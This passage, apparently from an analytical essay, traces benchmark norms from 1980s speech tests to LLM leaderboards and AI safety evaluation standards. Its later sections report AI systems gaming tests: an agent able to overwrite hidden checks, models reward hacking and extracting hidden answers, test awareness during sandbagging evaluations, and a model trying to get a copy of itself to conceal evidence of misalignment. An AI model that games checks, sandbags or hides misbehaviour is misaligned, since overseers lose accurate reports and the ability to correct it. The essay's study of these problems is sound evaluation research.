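Liberman attributes the fading of these objections to researchers finding the tests useful in their own work. With practice data and an automatic scorer, they could change one part of a system, run it again, and keep the change if the error rate fell. People who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Such frequent testing makes withheld data more important, because someone who tries hundreds of changes will keep a few that helped on the practice recordings only by luck.

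The funders also benefited, because they could plot error rates from year to year and show their superiors that their funding was producing results. DARPA began with two participants, but it controlled the research budgets of many more groups, so it didn't need to wait for volunteers.

By the end of 1993, groups from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were volunteering for the tests without being DARPA contractors, according to *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994). (DARPA was then called ARPA.) These groups had no grant to lose, and presumably joined because everyone they wanted to compare themselves with was taking the tests. Their participation is much better evidence of a shared norm than the compliance of contractors.

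In 1992 NIST and DARPA also started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which applied the method to searching large collections of documents. Most participants covered their own costs. Nobody could read the whole collection for every query, so NIST's assessors judged only the documents that participating systems had ranked highly and treated the rest as irrelevant. This made such a large test practical, but it could unfairly lower the score of a later system that found a relevant document all the others had missed.

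NIST used shared tests for many other problems, including machine translation, identifying speakers and languages, and finding spoken terms in recordings, according to a list from about 2008 on its speech group's website. Shared tasks are now routine in language research. In 2017 an annual speech and language workshop ran entirely on industry money for the first time, so shared tasks seem able to survive without Wayne or his budget.

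By 1992 the naval sentences had become too limited, because they were artificial and people read them aloud instead of speaking naturally. A design committee under Janet Baker of Dragon, a speech recognition company, planned a replacement based on *Wall Street Journal* articles. A separate coordinating committee of 12, mostly from competing laboratories, had to decide how to use it for testing. Doddington, who chaired the coordinating committee, writes in *CSR Corpus Development* that some members wanted to use any training data they liked, since more data might produce better systems. Others wanted everyone to train on the same data, so that a better score would point to a better method. After ten meetings the committee gave up on a single set of conditions and recommended several. But by then nobody seems to have questioned the division of data into training, practice and withheld test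 sets, which Doddington calls standard.

### Did the common task narrow the field?

When researchers all compete on one number, they may neglect whatever doesn't improve it. Koch and Peterson make this case in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), using interviews, archives and an analysis of publications. They argue that researchers in most sciences judge work slowly and by several criteria at once, such as whether a theory is simple or explains anything. From the late 1980s, AI researchers increasingly judged methods by their accuracy on set tasks. This suited *deep learning*, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, because developers could reliably raise accuracy by adding data and computing power. Research on other methods shrank, and so did interest in systems that people could understand or run cheaply.

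*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists some approaches that faded after about 2014, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines. It also quotes Koch and Peterson's argument that if only a record score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning made the older kind of judgement harder. Reviewers can't easily assess the reasoning inside an opaque network, so they need a score more.

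In 1986 a CMU team was sorting pictures of speech sounds into piles by hand, to find features that would tell the sounds apart. ANGEL, CMU's entry in the first DARPA test, came from this tradition. By April 1988 CMU was reporting results for Sphinx, which learned statistical patterns from recordings. Statistical methods went on to dominate the field. The tests gave researchers a fair way to discover that a less intuitive approach made fewer mistakes, though a critic could say they also drove out an approach that tried to explain how speech works.

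The history of deep learning also supports the defenders of benchmarks. Neural networks were unfashionable until one won ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest, in 2012. A common test fixes the goal but leaves the method open, so an outsider with a strange idea can win without first persuading a committee of experts. Critics who call benchmarks inherently conservative are therefore only partly right, though benchmarks probably do discourage ideas that need several years of poor scores before they work.

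Koch and Peterson themselves accept that AI made its most dramatic progress after adopting benchmarks, and largely because of them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats this success as undeniable but finds the scientific case for benchmarks much less clear than the case against them. Nobody can rerun the past 40 years without shared tests to see which neglected methods would have flourished. The critics have a stronger case about what the tests left out, since a system's error rate doesn't show how much electricity it used or whether anyone can explain its mistakes.

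### NIST's new tests for AI models

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), another neutral test on data that developers haven't seen. Owners of unpublished data can submit the data with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and the uncertainty in them.

AITE guards its test data more closely than the 1987 tests did. NBS sent the recordings to the laboratories, which ran the tests themselves and could have cheated. NIST now tests the models in its own closed environment, so developers never receive the data. This also lets NIST use data that its owners would not want to publish.

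The first three tests all ask a model to interpret images, and NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the details.

| Subject | Test items | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety emergencies | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Pallett's 1985 caution survives in NIST's *FAQs*, which warn that good results on so few tasks should not lead anyone to expect similar results on new ones. NIST hopes that some generalisation will be possible once it has many more tasks, and its plan mentions hundreds.

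It is uncertain whether developers will take part. Participation is voluntary, and unlike DARPA in 1987, NIST is not offering participants research contracts. It offers a trustworthy comparison. That attracted the foreign volunteers of 1993, but the contest they joined already had serious competitors. AITE, by contrast, opened with results from a single model, listed as "Example Model 1".

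## Machine learning leaderboards: norms that wore out and were repaired

In the speech tests of 1987, a government laboratory chose the recordings and held them back until the test. Machine-learning researchers kept comparing systems on shared tests, but they often dropped the neutral scorer. They could download a test, run it on their own computers and announce the result. This worked surprisingly well for image recognition and much worse for language models.

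### ImageNet and the weekly limit

The ImageNet contest had a neutral scorer. The contest asked programs to sort 100,000 photographs into 1,000 categories, and three American universities ran it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*. Each team could send its program's answers to the organisers' server twice a week, and the server returned a score.

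In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%. AIwire (2015) gives 4.8% for Google, 4.94% for Microsoft and 5.1% for humans. Three days later the organisers noticed unusual activity in the server's records. A statement from ImageNet (2015) says a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit allowed about 48.

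Extra submissions give a team more chances at a lucky score, but here that advantage was very small. Suppose 200 versions of a program all have a true error rate of 4.6% and make their mistakes independently. On 100,000 photographs, chance typically moves each measured rate by about 0.07 percentage points, and the best of the 200 will look about 0.18 points better than it really is. That is most of Baidu's lead over Google, but the best of 48 would look about 0.15 points better, so the extra submissions added only about 0.03 points. Versions of the same program also tend to fail on the same photographs, which makes both the 0.18 and the 0.15 smaller. The organisers pointed out a second advantage, which is harder to calculate: the team could use the test to decide which ideas to pursue next.

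The organisers told Baidu that its results were not comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay away for 12 months. According to the South China Morning Post, Baidu apologised for a "mistake" but later found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and fired a member of the team. The organisers had no legal power over Baidu, but they could enforce the rule because they ran the server and could see who was using it.

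### Rebuilding the test

Most researchers didn't need the server because they developed and tested their programs on ImageNet's validation set, a separate collection of photographs with public labels. After years of this, their programs might have become good at labeling those particular photographs but few others.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check whether classifiers would do as well on new images. They selected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. Every classifier they tried did worse on the new set. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress.

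The rankings hardly changed, however. Recht and colleagues found that a program's new score was roughly 1.11 times its old one, minus 20.2 points. A program that got 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and one that got 80% would get about 68.6%, so the better program's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11. If later programs had got ahead by adapting to the old photographs, their lead should have shrunk.

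Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were simply a little harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. This is reassuring about reusing a test to compare programs, but it makes the score itself look fragile. A claim that a program beats humans could depend on how strictly someone filtered out unclear photographs.

The same thing happened with CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that had probably been reused even more. In both cases, the programs had been tuned on the test but, as far as anyone knew, had not been trained on its answers, whereas language models often have been trained on the answers to their tests.

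### Tests in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which includes many public tests and their answers. They can therefore contaminate a test without realising it, whereas the groups in the 1987 speech tests knew that they had the text of the test sentences.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. For each problem, the model has to fix a reported fault, and automatic checks then run on the repaired program. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports probing three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Given only the identification number of one problem, Google's model recited much of the problem's description and the fix, including line numbers.

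OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

OpenAI's probing was aggressive, with another model that had the answers using up to 15 turns to try to elicit them, although OpenAI checked that it hadn't given them away. The experiment shows that contamination was present but doesn't measure how many points it added. Contamination may also have helped some models more than others, so there is less reason to trust the rankings than there was with ImageNet.

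### One exam, three scores

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU than Meta's paper had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the testing code.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A testing program has to turn those probabilities into an answer, and three widely used programs did this differently.

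| Testing program | What it treats as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code (Berkeley) | The most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM (Stanford) | The most probable next token of any kind | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI harness | The most probable full answer, with its letter and text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Suppose the right answer is A, and a model gives a 30% probability to the irrelevant word "Zygote", 25% to A, and less to the other letters. The Berkeley code ignores "Zygote" and marks the model right, while HELM marks it wrong. The EleutherAI program could mark it right or wrong, because it combines the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. That can penalise a correct answer for being long or oddly worded.

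LLaMA beat Falcon by nearly 8 points with the Berkeley code but lost by about 4 with EleutherAI's. All three programs used the same questions, and nobody had cheated. Hugging Face did not think any of the methods was clearly best. The Berkeley code may help weak models too much by ruling out nonsense answers, and it needs probabilities that some commercial developers don't release.

EleutherAI's contributors changed their program to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) went further by publishing every prompt and every model's answers, so that outsiders can find the reason for a strange score. Shared software has made scores on simple exams much easier to compare, even though libraries still differ. Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level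 science questions, matched independent runs. Scores on tests of agents are harder to compare, because the harness can change them by about ten points.

### Saturation and secret questions

A benchmark is *saturated* when it can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

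Their index compares the gap between the top and fifth-ranked models with the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance. If the gap is *R* standard errors wide, the index is exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the models are tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. On a test of 10,000 questions where the top model gets 92% and the fifth gets 90%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points, so *R* is about 5 and the index is practically zero. But Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to stop a few huge tests from dominating the results. This test then counts as 100 questions, *R* falls to about 0.5, and the index rises to 0.78, which they class as high.

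So the figure of 29 depends heavily on that choice. With the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category, though their order changes little. The index also can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck.

Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. About 43% of benchmarks released within the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

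Akhtar and colleagues also found that private tests were no less saturated than public ones, and warned benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 tests were private, so this is very weak evidence. Saturation is also the wrong way to judge secrecy, because withholding questions prevents models from memorising the answers, but a model that has mastered the subject will still get nearly everything right.

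Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, who hide some or all of their methods. In 2026 OpenAI nevertheless said it would invest in privately written tests and asked others to do the same. That seems right for new tests, as long as someone independent of the developer can inspect them.

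### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, uses visitors' questions instead of a fixed set. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

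Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some developers were testing many versions of a model under code names and publishing only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Similarly, a drug company could run twenty trials and publish one before journal editors required trials to be registered.

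The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In a small experiment on the site itself, they entered the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

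LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed, and that the two ratings for the identical model were within each other's margin of error. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 52% of contests instead of 50%, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year.

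LMArena is probably right that luck adds little, but new votes can't remove the advantage of choosing the version that voters like most. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the site's first reply on social media had ignored the main problem, that developers could quietly withdraw their other scores.

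For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operator added the downloadable version separately and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Goodhart's law* is usually put more simply as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The models that win votes on a leaderboard will mostly be the better ones as long as developers build them for other purposes. Once developers start choosing models for their votes, they may get answers that are more charming but no more accurate.

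But ImageNet was a target for years, and its rankings held up. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and its strength probably depends on whether developers can find an easier way to raise the score than improving what it is supposed to measure. On ImageNet, developers had no easy way to raise the score without getting better at recognising the photographs.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers had very unequal access to the site's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When the researchers trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

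Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, at perhaps three at a time. The operator, now called Arena, has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. But Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and it lists retired models publicly. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the scoring, including one in October 2026. These repairs are useful, but the public still can't see how many versions a developer tried or how the unpublished ones scored.

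### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. GSM8K, for example, uses grade-school maths problems to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence that it reasons well in general.

Psychologists check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure partly by comparing it with other tests. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). Scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both ideas to language models.

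For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, but the shortage of statistical tests is too large for that disagreement to explain.

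A test can also mislead because of where its questions come from. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Their eight recommendations include defining the skill, sampling questions properly, checking for contamination and studying the model's mistakes.

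Tests of agents have further problems, because the agent acts in a simulated environment and a program has to judge the outcome. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for these tests and applies it to ten popular ones. Seven of the ten had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or fail despite having it. Seven had faults in judging success, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

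In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the records alone. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could replace the hidden checks with one that always passed and score 100% without doing any of the work. OSWorld scored agents too low because websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered a leading agent's score on them by 28 points.

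The SWE-Lancer figure shows how far an agent could exploit the benchmark, not whether any tested agent did, so it doesn't mean that published scores were worthless. But running a do-nothing agent is a very simple check, and the builders of a popular benchmark had either not tried it or not acted on the result.

### Conference checklists

Conferences vet machine-learning research, as journals do in medicine. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist, encouraged authors to submit their code and invited other researchers to repeat the experiments in accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports on the programme but leaves open whether the checklist had a measurable effect on papers.

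Later evidence hasn't settled whether the checklist improved anything. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that language-research conferences were more likely to accept papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist. But careful researchers probably write better papers and also tick more boxes, so this correlation could appear even if the checklist had no effect.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) found in *Position* that the proportion of accepted papers with public code at five leading conferences had risen for several years but fell at all five in 2025. At two of them, the decline had begun in 2023. The checklists may have prevented a steeper fall, but they clearly haven't made sharing code a universal norm. Authors already have an incentive to share, since papers with code get more than twice as many citations on average, though this may be because better papers are more likely to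 come with code.

Hicsonmez and colleagues don't expect conferences to require code. They propose that authors submit the records of their experiments and that a reviewer rerun the program that calculates the scores. Five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes to check a short scoring program and 45 to 60 minutes to check a longer one. A dishonest author could still forge the results file, but the check would catch many honest mistakes. It would also make someone responsible for checking, which most journals never did with CONSORT.

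### Retiring a test

Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard after about a year. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on several of the old tests, including MMLU, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination.

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified for faulty marking as well as contamination. It had created this version in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one. In 2026 it audited 138 of the 500 chosen problems, picking ones that one of its models had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. One set of checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem. The faults affect at least 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above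 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. This would help because a developer leading on an old test has a reason to keep quoting it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found less contamination. But it can only advise its competitors to stop using SWE-bench Verified, whereas the Transaction Processing Performance Council could retire a worn-out database test for all its members in 1995.

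## AI safety evaluation: what testers now agree to report

A misleading coding score may lead a customer to buy the wrong model. AI safety evaluations have many of the same faults as coding evaluations, and developers use them to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

Many of these evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into a company's network by itself. In others, testers attack a model's *safeguards*, the filters, monitors and refusals meant to stop people misusing it. *Propensity* tests measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and safety testers use them to look for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes what the organisation looked for when it tested Meta's Muse Spark in 2026, including sabotage, covert actions, attempts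 by the model to copy itself elsewhere, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

### From improvised tests to shared software

In early 2023 a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before release to see whether it could acquire resources and copy itself. The team had no established set of tasks to use and never had the final version of the model, so another group would have struggled to repeat the work.

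METR published a standard format in 2024 for the tasks used to evaluate AI models. The format packages a task's instructions, required software and scoring code together, so another tester can run the task without asking METR how it works.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its testing toolkit, Inspect, as free software the same year. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions, a solver and a scorer. The solver contains the prompts, tools and control code, so it serves as the harness. Testers can measure how much the harness affects the score by changing the solver and keeping the questions and scorer the same.

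METR later moved its own tests from Vivaria, its earlier software, to Inspect, though no law required the switch. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up.

Two testers who both use Inspect can still choose different prompts, tools and token limits. Between August 2025 and July 2026, four groups published guidance on how to make these choices or report them.

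### What the four documents have in common

The earliest of these standards is STREAM, a checklist for AI developers' reports on chemical and biological safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 outside experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). A report gets one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Like CONSORT, which the paper cites as a precedent, STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting.

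In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and invited comments until the end of March. OpenAI published its playbook for outside testers in May. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Best Practice*. The network, which had a different name when its institutes got three different scores on SQuAD2.0, wrote the guide for *third-party evaluators*, testers who are neither the developer nor under the developer's control. The guide built on NIST's work, which it still cited as a draft.

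Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the American draft practice by practice, so readers can compare all four.

| | STREAM | NIST draft | OpenAI playbook | Network guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Capability, threat, and scores that would settle the matter | Objective of the test, with qualified conclusions | Comparison, capability ceiling or safeguard test | Purpose and a precise definition of what the test measures |
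| System | Model version and active safeguards | Settings used in the test | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Model version, provider, settings and safeguards |
| Budget | Number of runs | Number of trials per question, weighed against cost | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and money | Reasoning effort and number of trials |
| Elicitation | Techniques, in enough detail to judge them | "Performance optimization" | Harness choices and how well they fit the claim | Each change tried, and the reason for it |
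| Validity checks | Quality of grading, comparison with humans | Debugging and statistical uncertainty | Cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging | Cheating, test awareness, contamination and faulty model servers |

The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the four groups had reached the same list independently. The network started from NIST's draft. OpenAI uses METR's tests as examples, and METR staff helped write STREAM. The documents also agree more on the headings than on the details. For example, OpenAI asks for far more on budgets than STREAM does, probably because OpenAI was writing about agents that can work for hours, while STREAM mostly concerns sets of questions.

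STREAM (McCaslin et al.) has the strictest requirements for explaining what a score would mean. Its example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score requires further investigation, because the model might still be useless in a laboratory. STREAM also asks whether the developer set the threshold before running the test, which serves the same purpose as registering a clinical trial's primary outcome in advance.

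Some details are too dangerous to publish. Under STREAM, a developer can leave them out without losing points if it shows them to an independent body and that body vouches for them in the report. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends publishing one example question with any hazardous details blacked out. Canada's AI safety institute suggests in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that testers withhold dangerous datasets but explain how they made and checked them.

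### How hard the tester tried

*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance from a model. A low score from one clumsy prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model. The opposite mistake is to keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the particular questions in the test.

The network says that tuning prompts and settings on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. To prevent this, it recommends splitting the questions into three groups. The tester explores with a handful, tunes on 70–80%, and uses the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score. Speech researchers divided their recordings in much the same way in the 1980s.

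The split makes the final score imprecise on small tests. Out of 100 questions, a tester might explore with 3, tune on 75 and keep 22 for the final test. If the model gets 11 of the 22 right, its score is 50%, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

The harness can also determine whether a capability appears. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when its harness used *compaction*, which keeps the important information from earlier in the task when the record gets too long. A tester using a harness without compaction would have underestimated the model.

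The token budget matters at least as much. UK AISI built two simulated networks for models to attack, one of which takes 32 steps to break into completely. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance showed no sign of levelling off, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

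UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why a fixed token budget distorts results. On software and cyber tasks, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A model with a fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and the tester may mistake a shortage of tokens for a lack of ability.

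The token budget has a large effect on a model's measured *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that it completes with a given reliability. For the best models on UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. But extra tokens didn't help on a healthcare benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because the models had no good way to check their own answers.

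OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $500, an attacker should expect to spend about $25,000 per success, assuming the attempts are independent. Many criminal groups could afford that, even though a 2% success rate looks reassuring.

### The same conditions or the best conditions?

Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% on a test in the same harness. Engineers then build the best harness they can for each model, and A scores 65% while B scores 75%. A customer who plans to use the shared harness should buy A, but someone concerned about what a determined attacker could do should worry more about B.

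The four documents don't settle which comparison testers should make. NIST's draft includes both comparability and performance optimization among its design principles. The network says testers should always score answers the same way, but standardise prompts and settings more or less strictly depending on what they want to know. OpenAI also says the choice depends on the claim, with a shared set-up for comparing models and the strongest credible one for finding out what a single model can do.

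This is sensible advice, and a clear label would prevent a lot of confusion. But "use the strongest credible set-up" is closer to a norm than a standard, because it is harder to check than a rule that every model gets the same set-up. An outsider can confirm from the logs that two models had the same tools and token limit, but not that the tester found the best available prompt, since a better one may exist that nobody has tried.

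Testing models under identical conditions can also bias comparisons. UK AISI capped its narrow cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. It has since found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the cap holds them back more than older ones. For models released over the past year, it estimates that the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months on the smaller budget, they would double about every three months on the larger one. The institute now tests models at several budgets and reports how performance changes, which is better than using one cap but costs much more.

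METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its testers first try a model on a small set of tasks, choose a suitable harness from several, and fix any spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. This method is a compromise because the models don't all get the same harness, but they face the same tasks and procedure.

OpenAI proposes its open-source harness, Codex CLI, as one possible common set-up for comparing coding agents. Anyone can inspect the code, but OpenAI's models may well be better suited to a harness that OpenAI built, so its competitors have a good reason to ask for a different one.

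### When the model cheats

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long each task takes a human expert. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 6 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 75% of two-hour tasks, half of six-hour tasks and 25% of 18-hour tasks. Few tasks in the set are very long, so changing the verdict on some of them can move the whole curve.

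METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

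| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All three ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated have faults. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes rewards cheating rather than the skill being tested. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

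METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could see different amounts of cheating from the same model even if they scored it the same way. OpenAI and the network both tell testers to look for cheating. Readers also need to know how testers counted it, which OpenAI explicitly asks them to report.

### When the model knows it is a test

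*Test awareness* means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that someone is testing it. This is a bigger problem for propensity tests than for most capability tests, because noticing a test may change how a model behaves but doesn't give it abilities it lacks.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by making it appear that a high score could lead the developer to remove the model's abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task, which, taken alone, is a very good result.

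Apollo then examined the model's written reasoning. In the third task, 52% of samples from the sandbagging condition showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none when the incentive was absent. Some samples called it a "sandbagging/deception eval", according to a passage quoted in *GPT5.5 released*. The difference suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it was not inclined to sandbag, or because it realised it was being tested. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI is right that publishing the 52% figure lets readers see the problem.

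The network advises testers to report any sign a model expresses that it is aware of being tested, and to discuss how that awareness might affect the results. It also warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it in its output, and that measuring this unexpressed awareness is an unsolved research problem.

OpenAI found cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared these incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because fewer detected incidents could mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

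### What the agreement leaves out

The network's guide covers only automated tests that already exist, and most of the practices in it concern capabilities. The network put all of the following outside its scope:

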